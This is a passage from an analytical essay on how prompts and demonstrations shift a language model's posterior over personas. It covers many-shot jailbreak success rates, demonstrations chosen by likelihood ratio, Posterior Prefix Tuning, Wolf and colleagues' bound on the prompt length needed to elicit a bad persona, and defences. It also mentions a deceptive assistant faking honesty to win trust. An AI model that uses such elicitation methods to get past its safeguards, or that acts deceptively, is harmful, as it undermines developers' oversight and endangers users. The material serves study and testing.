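| 12 | 46.9% | 50.5% |

Zhang and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to some of their measurements, using the number of demonstrations and three other features of the prompt. It predicted the remaining success rates with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points. The curve gives every demonstration equal weight, but in these figures later demonstrations seem to add less. For GPT-5.4, the first four demonstrations added 1.2 to the log-odds, and the next eight together added only 0.8. The success rates also don't jump suddenly, perhaps because they average over many requests with different crossover points.

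These success rates reflect more than the effect of demonstrations, because Zhang and colleagues also altered the inputs, including the final request, to make the attack stronger. Their list of prohibited requests includes medical, legal and financial advice. Many assistants give such advice when asked, which may explain part of the high success rate without demonstrations.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, found a very different curve. They showed demonstrations of reckless financial advice to Gemini 3.1 Pro, then asked it a broad set of questions, mostly about other subjects, which tests whether the bad character carries over. After two demonstrations, 41% of the scored answers were misaligned. The share was still 40% after eight, but fell to 27% after 16 and 8% after 64.

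The curve resembles the one for the reader who suspected staging and found the demonstrations most convincing after four. Gemini also refused more often when the prompts were longer, as we would expect if it had detected something wrong. But the sweep used only one set of demonstrations, and Liu and colleagues point out that the decline might come from the particular examples or the length of the prompt rather than the number of demonstrations.

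Demonstrations had little visible effect on other models. In a small screening test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but with 32 answers per condition, the test could have missed a true rate of up to about 9%. The older Qwen2.5 72B gave none even after 128 demonstrations. Anil and colleagues found that larger models learned faster from demonstrations, but these results suggest that size alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a model is.

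The rise with more demonstrations therefore appears in some current models, over short ranges and on some tasks. Neither study gave a frontier model more than 64 demonstrations, so neither tested the several hundred with which Anil and colleagues found that the attack worked on Claude 2.0.

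## Which prompts and demonstrations carry the most evidence?

The equations for demonstrations treat every example as equally strong. In fact, some texts change a model's posterior much more than others of the same length, so someone writing a short prompt has an optimisation problem. For a target persona k and a text x, Bayes' rule gives

P(k | x) = P(k) × P(x | k) / P(x)

The writer can't change the prior, P(k), so the best text is the one with the highest P(x | k) / P(x), where P(x) is the text's average probability across all the personas, weighted by their priors. With only two personas, this is the text with the largest likelihood ratio between them.

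A text can be typical of a persona but poor evidence for it, as when con artists and honest advisers use the same opening line. People seem to have some sense of the difference. The coin-flip sequence HHTHT looks more like it came from a fair coin than HHHHH does, although a fair coin produces each of them 1 time in 32. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) proposed in *The Rational Basis of Representativeness* that a good example of a process is one that makes that process more probable. On this account, HHHHH is a bad example of a fair coin because a two-headed coin explains it much better.

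### Why the best prompt can be atypical

Suppose a network has learned to predict flips from two equally common coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time. The best ten-flip prompt for making it predict like the 70% coin is ten heads, even though that coin lands heads ten times in a row only 2.8% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the 70% coin by 3.5 (0.7 / 0.2), and each tail multiplies them by 0.375 (0.3 / 0.8). Ten heads therefore multiply the odds by about 276,000, while seven heads and three tails, the coin's average result, multiply them by about 339.

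This example comes from Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, who confirmed by exhaustive search that the best prompt is all heads. But the answer depends on the other coins in the training data. If we add an equally common coin that lands heads 90% of the time, ten heads become strong evidence for the wrong coin:

| Heads in ten flips | Posterior of the 70% coin, two coins | Posterior of the 70% coin, three coins |
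| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 79.6% | 78.7% |
| 6 | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 82.1% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 54.6% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 7.5% |

With three coins, the best prompt has six heads. Nobody could work this out from the target alone.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the rule-breaking persona, R, from the Assistant, A, is the average log-likelihood ratio of text that R writes. It measures how much evidence a writer gets from R's replies without selecting among them. In the running example, a fair sample of R's replies contains one refusal for every four grants, and each refusal cancels one grant. The average log-likelihood ratio is therefore 0.6 × log 4 per exchange, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds by 2.3. Bringing R to even odds takes about eight fairly sampled exchanges, compared with five hand-picked ones.

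### Experiments with every possible prompt

Wenliang and colleagues worked with binary sequences because they could check every prompt up to 15 tokens long. They also kept the original two coins for training and changed the target to a 60% coin, which was missing from the training data. The share of heads in the best prompt had no obvious connection to 60%, and the best prompt length changed irregularly with the length of the sequence to be predicted.

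In practice, a prompt engineer has to score prompts on a limited sample of data. The prompt that scored highest often wasn't the best one, because many prompts were almost as good as the best. A larger sample didn't always help, even for an ideal Bayesian predictor.

Wenliang and colleagues tested the common practice of showing a model how an expert does the task. They trained networks on records of players, ranging from random to expert, choosing between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each prompt contained eight moves and their results, and the network then played 300 moves on new machines. Networks earned less with prompts taken from the expert than with the best prompts. They also earned less with expert prompts than with a handwritten prompt in which the player did no exploring. In the best prompts, the player mostly stuck with the machine that was paying out.

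The likelihood ratio may explain this. An expert has to try both machines at the start, which looks much like random play. A random player seldom stays with a winning machine for long, so a record of a player staying with one is better evidence of skill, even if a real expert would explore more.

Wenliang and colleagues also ran a smaller test with real language models and film reviews. The prompts that best helped a model predict positive or negative reviews did not always share the reviews' sentiment, and they differed between models. The search rarely found the best prompt when it scored prompts on 250 reviews, and it needed about 1,700 reviews to find it half the time. The researchers don't claim that the coin results predict how frontier models behave.

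### Teaching a learner with few examples

Machine teaching studies the same problem from the view of a teacher who knows the right answer and wants to teach it with as few examples as possible. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) defines the teaching dimension as the size of the smallest set of examples that teaches the learner that answer. Suppose a learner has to find the point on a line where labels change from white to black. With n randomly chosen examples, the learner's error is roughly proportional to 1/n. A teacher needs only two examples, one just to each side of the boundary.

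For Bayesian learners, Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, writes the teacher's problem as choosing the examples D that minimise

−log P(target | D) + cost of D

In one of Zhu's cases, the learner must choose between two bell curves, centred on −0.25 (the target) and 0.25, each with a variance of 0.5. An example at the target's centre multiplies the odds in its favour by only 1.28. An example at −3 multiplies them by 20, although the target is about 1,900 times less likely to produce a number near −3 than one near its centre. Examples further to the left always give stronger evidence, so there is no best example unless their range is limited.

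Good examples also compensate for what the learner already believes. In another case, the learner expects three outcomes to occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, as confidently as if it had seen ten observations. The true rates are 10%, 30% and 60%. A representative set of ten examples would contain the outcomes 1, 3 and 6 times, but Zhu's method picks 0, 2 and 8. This moves the learner's estimates to 30%, 25% and 45%, while the representative set moves them only to 35%, 30% and 35%. With no penalty for using more examples, the method uses more than 3,000 in almost exactly the true proportions, which Zhu calls brute-force teaching.

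Zhu's teacher knows the learner's prior and likelihoods exactly, but nobody writing a prompt for a commercial model knows the model's. The learner is also a credulous receiver, because it updates as if the examples were a random sample. Zhu notes that a learner who expects to be taught might need only one example at the boundary between white and black, because it would guess that the teacher had put the example exactly on the boundary. A helpful teacher is more effective when the receiver knows that someone chose the text, but the same knowledge limits what the prosecutor can achieve.

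### Choosing demonstrations for language models

Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, tested the likelihood-ratio criterion on language models. They used 99 personas, including agreeable and conscientious ones, each with 500 statements that fit the persona and 500 that don't. To score a statement, they trained a copy of the model on the persona's statements and measured how much more probable the statement was under the copy than under the original. They put the three highest-scoring statements in the context, with the persona's answers, and asked the model whether it would say various new statements. Llama 2 7B Chat gave the persona's answer 65.5% of the time without demonstrations. With three demonstrations, the results were:

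| How Choi and Li chose the demonstrations | From all statements | From fitting statements only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest probability under the persona | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| At random | 79.7% | 91.5% |
| Highest likelihood ratio | 88.1% | 93.1% |

The most probable statements did worse than random ones. Those for an interest in literature included "Books are an important part of my life", which many people with no special interest in it might say. The likelihood ratio favoured longer statements, such as one about enjoying discussions of what poems mean and how writers' lives influenced their work.

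These results support the criterion, but less strongly than the first column suggests. When every candidate fitted the persona, the criterion's advantage over random choice fell from 8.4 percentage points to 1.6, so most of the original advantage probably came from avoiding statements that didn't fit. The scores sum log-probabilities over all the words in a statement, so choosing the most probable statements favours short ones, while longer ones have more room for a large difference between the two models. Part of what Choi and Li measured may therefore be the benefit of longer demonstrations.

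Demonstrations that work well on a questionnaire may also fail to convey the character. *IROTE* (2025) reports that, in preliminary experiments, questionnaire items chosen by Choi and Li's method produced good scores on the questionnaire but very poor results on other tasks. If the model had inferred a persona, the effect should have carried over to those tasks. It seems to have learned mainly how to answer that kind of question. The likelihood ratio a writer calculates for a persona can therefore be a bad estimate of the evidence the model takes from the text.

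Choosing each demonstration separately can also produce a poor set. *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models* (2023) describes a method that picks the examples that individually give the intended task the highest posterior probability. The paper acknowledges that treating examples as independent is a simplification, since some may work well only in combination. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that a posterior-based method chose 128 demonstrations for a multiple-choice test with options A to D, of which 75 had the answer D and none had the answer B. A model could easily learn from this set that the answer is usually D.

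### Posterior Prefix Tuning

For pre-release testing, the useful question is often which prompt produces a certain behaviour, whatever persona is behind it. Baker and colleagues give each possible continuation a score, such as 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and look for the prompt with the highest expected score. If the mixture formula holds, the objective splits into two parts:

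expected score of prompt z = Σₖ P(k | z) × (average score of what source k writes after z)

Posterior Prefix Tuning first has the network generate 5,000 long sequences from an empty context. Each sequence acts as a sample from the network's prior, because its frequencies reveal which source the network was imitating. To evaluate a prompt, the method weights each sampled source by the probability that the source would produce that prompt. With the two coins, for example, a prompt of two heads has a probability of 0.04 under the 20% coin and 0.49 under the 70% coin. The expected chance of another head is therefore (0.04 × 0.2 + 0.49 × 0.7) / 0.53, or 66%.

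The search doesn't need to run the network again, and the same samples work for any score. Baker and colleagues gradually adjust a recipe for generating prompts, such as the proportion of heads, rather than trying prompts one by one, then convert the best recipe into a prompt.

They compared Posterior Prefix Tuning with greedy coordinate gradient, the search method behind Zou and colleagues' nonsense strings, which uses the network's gradients to decide which tokens to change. The tests used prompts of 6 or 50 binary tokens, four-token continuations, and two small transformers, one trained on coin flips and the other on sequences in which each token depends on the one before. On the second transformer, Posterior Prefix Tuning was usually much better at producing continuations typical of a chosen process. For a process that repeats the previous token 90% of the time, its average log score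 with 50-token prompts was −0.53, compared with −1.72 for gradient search (higher is better).

With 50-token prompts, gradient search did better than Posterior Prefix Tuning at matching a target frequency of heads on the coin-flip transformer. It also did much better at making the second transformer produce balanced brackets (0 for opening, 1 for closing), succeeding 61% of the time with 50-token prompts, compared with about 2% for Posterior Prefix Tuning. With six-token prompts, the more precise version of Posterior Prefix Tuning found the best possible prompt in every run.

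One possible explanation is that a prompt affects both which source is probable and what that source writes next. A source that nearly always alternates between opening and closing brackets will write "()()" after a closing bracket but ")()(" after an opening one. A prompt could therefore select the right source and still fail because it ends with the wrong token. Baker and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that their conversion step finds the best actual prompt.

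They also say that real-world transformers fit the underlying model "at best loosely". A chat model's personas can't be identified by counting ones and zeros, and even if they could, sampling could easily miss rare ones. A persona with a prior of one in a million has a 99.5% chance of not appearing in 5,000 samples. These rare characters may be the ones testers worry about most.

### Helpful uses

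Some developers already automate the search for failures. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic released *Bloom*, a tool that takes a description of a behaviour, generates scenarios that might bring it out, and measures how often and how severely it occurs. They published results for four behaviours in 16 models. This kind of test estimates how common a behaviour is across the generated scenarios, but a low rate doesn't rule out an unusual context that reliably produces the behaviour. Finding such a context requires a search more like Baker and colleagues'.

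Well-chosen information can also make a model more capable. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion*, trained a small model to choose which of seven pieces of information about a problem to show a larger one. When GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, made the choice, the larger models improved by an average of 16.1% in mathematics and 13.7% in writing code. The sender and receiver have the same objective in this setup, so the receiver has no reason to discount the information.

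Developers can also use the likelihood ratio when writing system prompts and demonstrations to keep a model in a helpful persona. Suppose an honest assistant is polite in 99% of its replies and a deceptive one in 98%, while the honest one points out its own unnoticed mistakes 90% of the time and the deceptive one 10%. One demonstration of owning up to a mistake then provides as much evidence of honesty as about 216 polite replies. Developers should therefore prefer demonstrations of situations in which a good character and a plausible bad one would act differently. Such situations are harder to find if the bad character is good at imitation. If a deceptive assistant would own up to small mistakes to win trust, a demonstration of owning up is much weaker evidence of honesty.

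## Is there a limit to what a prompt can make a model do?

One line of theory implies that a few sentences can bring out almost any bad character that training has left in a model, however rare. Another implies that no prompt can produce some quite simple behaviours. Both can be true, because a prompt only changes the relative influence of what a model already contains. A character's low initial probability gives little protection, but a prompt can't bring out something the model lacks, and often can't produce a chosen mix of what it has.

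### How little a small prior protects

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some type of behaviour, such as politeness. They then write the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P(text) = w × P₋(text) + (1 − w) × P₊(text)

The weight w is the prior probability of the ill-behaved component, P₋. Each component can contain many personas, since any collection of personas can be sorted into two groups. The average score of the next sentence from P₋ must be at most some negative number, g, whatever the prompt. The components must also be distinguishable, meaning that in text sampled from P₋, each new sentence raises the log-odds of P₋ against P₊ by more than a fixed amount, β, on average, however much text came before it.

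Under these conditions, Wolf and colleagues prove that for any ε above zero there is a prompt of

(1/β) × [log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4] sentences

after which the model's average score is below g + ε. The model then behaves almost as badly as its bad component.

The proof considers texts of n sentences sampled from P₋. The log-likelihood ratio of a text is the sum of its sentences' contributions, so its average over these texts is more than n × β. At least one text must have a ratio at least as high as the average, and that text reduces the odds of P₊ against P₋ to at most e^(−nβ) / w. Scores differ by at most 2, so the model's average score after that text exceeds that of P₋ by at most twice the posterior probability of P₊. This excess falls below ε when n is large enough, which proves the theorem.

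The required prompt length depends on the prior only through its logarithm, so making the bad component a million times rarer adds 13.8/β sentences. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest that log(1/w) lies between 18 and 30, or a prior between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion. They put β between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula then gives 1.1 to 6.7 sentences, so a prompt of two to seven sentences is enough.

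The theorem only proves that such a text exists, but a further result shows that most sufficiently long texts from P₋ work if the evidence per sentence doesn't vary too much. With the values Wolf and colleagues measured for one trait, six sentences are enough at least 90% of the time.

None of this breaks the p/t ceiling, because the model here is a credulous receiver.

### Protective prompts, refusals and repeated sampling

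A developer can start the context with text that is evidence for P₊. Suppose each protective sentence adds at most β′ to the log-odds of P₊ on average. To cancel this evidence, the attacker needs about β′/β extra sentences for every protective one, plus an allowance for chance. For one trait, Wolf and colleagues estimate β = 20 and β′ = 30. With the rarest bad component in their range, a ten-sentence protective prompt then raises the guaranteed length from about 2 sentences to about 21.

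Prompts of these lengths are guaranteed to be enough, but shorter ones may also work. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, a default protective prompt delayed the change in behaviour by only about one sentence.

In a conversation, the model's refusals have the same effect as a protective prompt. While the model is well-behaved, each reply is evidence for P₊, and the user must write enough to outweigh it. A user who proceeds in small steps therefore needs more text in total than one who puts everything in the first message. But the effect reverses once the model starts to misbehave, because its replies then become evidence for P₋. The user can also remove the refusals by starting a new conversation.

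Another defence is to sample several replies and return the best one. If the scoring is perfect, a bad reply gets through only when every sample comes from P₋. When the two components are equally probable, the chance that ten samples are all bad is 1 in 1,024. But if β is 5, one more sentence multiplies the odds of P₋ by 148 and raises that chance to 93.5%. Taking N samples adds (log N)/β sentences to the guaranteed length, so even a thousand samples add at most 1.4 sentences when β is at least 5. The theorem assumes that the system must return one of the samples, so it doesn't cover a system that can reject them all.

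### The test on Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract the components of a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. For P₋, they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model, to make statements showing a bad trait. The unmodified chat model stood in for P₊. Each eight-token continuation from the bad copy provided about 20 units of evidence (in natural logarithms) on agreeableness, and roughly half as much on hostility to immigration.

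They then gave the chat model increasingly long texts written by a bad copy. For each trait they used ten texts, sampled 32 replies at each length and classified them by hand, judging each reply by its first sentence. The replies changed from good to bad once the text was a few sentences long. For agreeableness, the fitted values of w and β predicted a change after about three sentences, close to the observed length.

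This demonstrates the mechanism reasonably well, but the numbers may not apply to anything else. The bad copies had learned from short questionnaire statements, so their text differed from the chat model's in both style and attitude, and both differences count towards β. The two measurements also used copies trained on differently formatted text. The chat model resisted the text from one copy, so it could stand in for P₊, but gave way to the text from the other. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, but a few hundred did.

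Wolf and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama 2 13B and estimated a β about five times smaller. They conjecture that post-training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, so that each bad sentence has more effect. This would cancel part of the benefit of a smaller prior. Arora and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models gives the conjecture only mixed support, since the efficiency K rose after instruction tuning for harmful requests but fell for malign traits.

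### Is the prior of a bad persona ever zero?

If w is zero, the theorem doesn't apply. w can be zero even though a standard language model gives every possible token some probability, because a model can produce bad sentences without containing a persistently bad component.

In the running example, if training completely removed the rule-breaking persona, R, the permissive Assistant, A, would still grant 20% of forbidden requests. But there would be no other persona for demonstrations to make more likely, so the chance of granting the next request would stay at 20% however many demonstrations the context contained. Wolf and colleagues say in their abstract that, within the limits of their framework, the result covers any behaviour with a finite probability of occurring. Those limits matter because the theorem requires a component that behaves badly throughout a text, not just occasionally.

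There is some evidence that bad characters survive post-training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for giving incorrect advice. In its written reasoning, the model then mentioned alternative personas much more often than the original did, including an "edgy persona" and some characters familiar from old jailbreaks. The researchers rewarded wrong answers, not these characters, so the model had probably learned about them earlier. However, the researchers brought them out by changing the weights, which doesn't show that a prompt could do the same.

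No practical test can establish that a persona's prior is zero, because sampling misses very rare personas. Under Wolf and colleagues' formula, with β = 5 and ε = 0.1, a seven-sentence prompt could bring out even a persona with a prior of one in a trillion.

### Does the evidence keep adding up?

The theorem also requires each new sentence to keep providing evidence, but Wolf and colleagues show that this condition can be weakened. If the evidence from the nth sentence shrinks in proportion to 1/n^η, with η below 1, the total still grows without limit, roughly as n^(1−η). Bigelow and colleagues' equation for demonstrations has the same form.

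If the evidence from each successive sentence shrinks faster, the total can have a limit. Suppose the nth sentence adds 5/n² to the log-odds. The total then never exceeds 8.2, however long the text, so the odds can rise by a factor of at most about 3,700. Text of this kind could raise a prior of one in a million to at most about 0.4%.

Suspicion of staging can cap the evidence from any text, not just from a run of grants. Suppose that, whichever persona is right, the model gives a probability of s to the text being the work of someone who imitates R perfectly. The probability of the text under A is then at least s times its probability under R. So

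P(text | R) / P(text | A) ≤ 1/s

With s = 1%, no text, however long, can multiply the odds of R by more than 100, so in the running example the posterior of R could never exceed 9.1%. A developer might try to build such a cap into a model. The tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro leave it unclear whether models already have one.

### What text cannot select

Genewein and colleagues asked when a prompt can turn a trained predictor into the best possible predictor for a particular task. A long enough prompt can always do this for an ideal Bayesian predictor if the target is a single task that had a positive prior in training, because the right text concentrates the posterior on that task.

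The researchers tested this with coin flips. They trained a transformer and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads one token at a time) on coins of every possible bias, all equally likely. They then tried all 64 possible prompts of six flips to get the networks to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, but none produced the best possible predictions.

The only obstacle here is the prompt's length. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor predicts heads on the next flip with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). One head in six flips gives 25%, and no heads in six gives 12.5%. A prompt with 20 heads in 100 flips would give 20.6%.

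A target that mixes two tasks is a different problem. Suppose a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability. A single head should raise the forecast of heads on the next flip from 50% to 68%. To predict this way, the network would have to give weight to both biases and none to those between them. But a prompt with mostly heads favours coins that land mostly heads, a prompt with mostly tails does the opposite, and a balanced prompt favours a fair coin. Genewein and colleagues prove that if all biases start out equally likely, the posterior has a single peak after any sequence of flips. With that starting point, one more head after three heads and three tails raises the ideal forecast only to 56%.

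The same could happen with personas. If a model had learned a range of assistants from strict to permissive, a context containing both refusals and grants would favour a moderately permissive one. If it had learned only A and R, the same context could leave it split between the two, because there would be no character in between. So the blends a prompt can produce depend on the gaps between the characters in training.

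The other limit applies to tasks that are substantially different from everything in training. A coin with a 20% bias doesn't count as new, even if no coin in training had exactly that bias. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what counts as new for a frontier model, since these models can carry out sophisticated procedures. They cite Petrov, Torr and Bibi, who found that prompts can bring out existing skills but may not be able to teach tasks that require new patterns of attention inside the network.

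A prompt might get around both limits by describing a distribution instead of giving examples of it, if the model has learned to treat the start of a text as a program for producing the rest. Genewein and colleagues construct a predictor that works like this, though they call it quite artificial. They also consider Solomonoff's universal predictor, an idealised mixture of all computable sources. A prompt can make it approximate any computable distribution, but the prompt may have to be very long. Chat models follow written descriptions, so asking one to pick between two characters at random might work where examples of both would fail.

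### What inputs other than text add

Genewein and colleagues also tried soft prompts, the numerical vectors that don't correspond to actual tokens. With six vectors, the model predicted the 20% coin almost perfectly, which no prompt of six flips could make it do. Soft prompts also improved predictions for the two-coin mixture, but even 25 vectors didn't reach the best possible result, which retraining the weights achieved.

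So soft prompts can be much more efficient than text without being able to make a model do everything. They work partly by pushing the network into states that no text produces, so the Bayesian theory doesn't determine their limits. Only someone who runs the model can enter soft prompts, so whether a given person can use them depends on how the model is deployed.

### How much a prompt can carry

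Some limits follow from counting. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens and 10¹⁰⁰ replies of twenty. Each prompt can make at most one reply more than 50% likely, so almost all of those replies are out of reach of any ten-token prompt. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove a general version of this for transformers with fixed weights. The limit restricts someone who wants one exact text that the model would otherwise be unlikely to write, but it hardly restricts someone who wants a certain kind of reply, because nearly all of the unreachable replies are gibberish.

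Yu and colleagues also prove that a short prompt has little effect on the average log-probability of the tokens in a sufficiently long reply. The character the prompt selected can still persist after the prompt's direct influence fades. The theorem compares the same reply with and without the prompt. If the reply starts in a villain's voice, that start is already evidence for the villain, so the prompt adds little to predictions of what comes later.

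Very long prompts have the opposite problem. For every transformer, there is some prompt length beyond which the question has little effect on the answer. An answer that is probable after one question is then almost equally probable after any other question of the same length that ends in the same token. An attacker gains little from a model that has taken on the right persona but ignores the request. The theorem doesn't give this length, which could be ten thousand tokens or ten billion.

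Finding a good prompt can also be hard. Yu and colleagues show that deciding whether a prompt of limited length can achieve a given result is NP-complete, which means that no known efficient method solves every case. But a search can still succeed in easy cases, and Wolf and colleagues got effective prompts just by sampling from a badly behaved model.

Other researchers have proved that prompts can make a transformer carry out any computation. Yu and colleagues point out that these results don't contradict their own, because the proofs use soft prompts or transformers built for the purpose. A network designed to execute its prompt as a program can do things that a network trained on ordinary text may not be able to do.

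*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) treats language as a channel that can carry only a limited amount of information about what a user wants. In its example, patients rate their pain on a ten-point scale. The model can't distinguish between patients who give the same rating, even if some of them need different treatment. More training can't remove the resulting error, because the missing information never reaches the model. A photograph could supply some of it, but only as much as the model's internal representation can hold.

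The amount of information a prompt can carry is a much smaller obstacle to selecting a persona. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 16.6 bits, so three tokens could in principle pick out one character in a trillion. In practice it takes far more text, because the model interprets tokens using likelihoods learned from ordinary writing, which is an inefficient way to specify a character.

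Mguni and colleagues also prove that if safety rules exclude the output a user ideally wants, some error remains even when the model understands the request perfectly. Their proof assumes that the excluded outputs are impossible. A separate program that blocks certain outputs can approximate this. A refusal that comes from the Assistant's character is a weaker constraint, because a prompt may be able to change the character.

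### Does a persona make a model more capable?

Telling a model that it is a brilliant chemist doesn't teach it any chemistry. At best, the prompt leads the model to use more of what it already knows.

The evidence on expert personas is mixed. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found that expert personas usually improved performance or made no significant difference. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert personas consistently lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and that the shortest persona did the least damage. On a set of open-ended tasks, long expert personas improved results in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information, but made coding worse.

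These results suggest that an expert persona mainly affects a model's style and how it approaches a task. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that irrelevant details about a persona could reduce performance by almost 30 percentage points. A persona can hide ability much more easily than it can create it, since a model that faithfully plays a beginner should make a beginner's mistakes.

The context can also extend what a model can do by supplying information, such as a manual or a worked method. The Assistant can use this information without changing character.

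Jailbreaking doesn't reliably reduce ability either. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss on benchmarks of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6.

### Which limits belong to the model and which to the deployment

If each token provides the same amount of evidence, the condition for a persona, k, to reach roughly even odds is

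number of tokens × evidence per token ≥ log(1 / P(k))

Current context windows make the first factor very large. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens. At that length, an average of only 0.00003 units of evidence per token is enough to offset a persona's prior of 1 in 10 trillion. A seven-sentence prompt uses a negligible part of the window.

The length of the context window matters more when later demonstrations count for less. In the running example, a persona with a prior of one in a trillion reaches even odds after 20 demonstrations if each counts in full. If the evidence grows with the square root of the number of demonstrations, reaching even odds takes about 400. At 200 tokens each, that is 80,000 tokens, which would fit easily in GPT-6 Astra's context window but not in a 32,000-token one.

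A model's provider can change this limit without retraining the model. Anthropic lists a context window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5 on its developer platform (*Claude Fable 5*), but 500,000 tokens for the same model in chat (*How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*).

| Ceiling | What it limits | What sets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support | Which characters and tasks text can select at all | The model: what training included and what it removed |
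| Evidence per token | How quickly text changes the posterior, and whether the total has a cap | The model: its learned likelihoods and any suspicion of staging |
| Length | How much evidence fits in the context | Mainly the deployment: the window and limits on each message |
| Capability | What the selected persona can actually do | The model, plus any tools and documents the deployment provides |

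Shortening the context window is the easiest change, but it mostly hurts people with long documents and doesn't stop a prompt that works in seven sentences. If someone can write as much as they like, developers can only prevent an unwanted persona by removing it completely or by capping the total evidence that text can provide for it.

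## Who controls the context, and what happens when several parties do?

The claim that whoever writes the context controls the character is easiest to assess when one person writes all of it. But a deployed model's context usually has several writers, and most of them can't see what the others have written. The developer trains the model, and a business called the operator builds a product on it. Many products also use agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as web search.

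| Writer | What it can change | What it can't change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The weights, and so the prior over personas | What others write in a given conversation |
| Operator | The system prompt, the tools, and how much users may write | The weights, and rules the developer reserves |
| User | Messages, uploaded files, and when to start again | Usually the system prompt and the record of the model's replies |
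| Authors of web pages, emails and tool results | Text that the model may fetch | When the model reads it, and what surrounds it |
| Other agents | Messages and shared files | The model's own instructions |
| The model itself | Its replies and notes, which return to its context | The text that came before them |

Software enforces some of these limits. For example, a user of a chat product can't edit the system prompt. Other limits are only tendencies the model learned in training. OpenAI assigns every instruction an authority level. A user who asks for a roast should generally get one, despite a default policy against abuse, but neither users nor operators are allowed to override OpenAI's hard rules. OpenAI trains the model to ignore attempts to do so, though a jailbreak may get around that training. Anthropic similarly lists itself, operators and users as the parties Claude should help.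 *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a separate level for each user's saved settings.

Unlike a user, someone who wrote a web page in the model's context usually doesn't see the model's reply and may not know what task the model is doing.

### Adding up the evidence

If the model simply updates on everything it reads, the writers' contributions add up:

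log-odds of R = log prior odds + operator's evidence + user's evidence + evidence from the model's own replies + …

Each term is the log-likelihood ratio of the text that writer added, given everything before it. In the running example, a grant multiplies the odds of the rule-breaking persona, R, by four and a refusal divides them by four. Suppose that the operator's system prompt includes two sample refusals, and that the user then stages seven grants:

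| Text added | Writer | Odds, R to A | Posterior of R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 1 : 999 | 0.1% |
| Two sample refusals | Operator | 1 : 15,984 | 0.006% |
| Seven staged grants | User | 1,024 : 999 | 50.6% |
| A refusal | Model | 256 : 999 | 20.4% |
| A second refusal | Model | 64 : 999 | 6.0% |
| Two more staged grants | User | 1,024 : 999 | 50.6% |

The user needs two more demonstrations to offset the model's two refusals, the same effect that appears in Wolf and colleagues' theorem on conversations. But after the seven staged grants, the model is about equally likely to grant or refuse the next request. If it had granted the request, the posterior of R would have risen to 80.4%. Averaged over both possible replies, the posterior stays at 50.6%, so the model's own replies don't make the Assistant more likely on average, although they push each conversation further towards one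 character or the other.

No writer has more authority than another in this sum. An operator's fixed prompt contributes a fixed amount, so a user who keeps writing will eventually outweigh it.

### When competing senders reveal more

A judge who hears from both sides may be better informed than one who hears from only one. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, prove that adding senders, or making their interests less aligned, can't reduce the information revealed and tends to increase it. Their proof assumes that every sender can add any further test to what the others have provided.

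In the prosecutor example, a defence lawyer could commission a second test that clears the 30 innocent defendants among the 60 whom the judge convicts, which would halve the convictions. Whenever the judge is unsure but would convict, the defence gains from a test that clears some of the innocent, and whenever she is unsure and would acquit, the prosecutor gains from a test that exposes some of the guilty. One side or the other can therefore gain from another test until the judge knows the truth about every defendant. Adding a second prosecutor instead would not lead to more disclosure, because both prosecutors would be happy with 60 convictions.

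People behave roughly as the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that two competing senders who disclosed information publicly, one after the other, revealed more in total than a single sender did.

The argument needs tests whose results depend on the truth. If an attacker stages five examples of the model granting a request and a defender stages five of it refusing, the examples cancel out, and a credulous model returns to its starting odds of 1 to 999, whichever persona is right. Whoever can write more examples will win. Often the user has no active opponent, because the operator finished writing before the user began.

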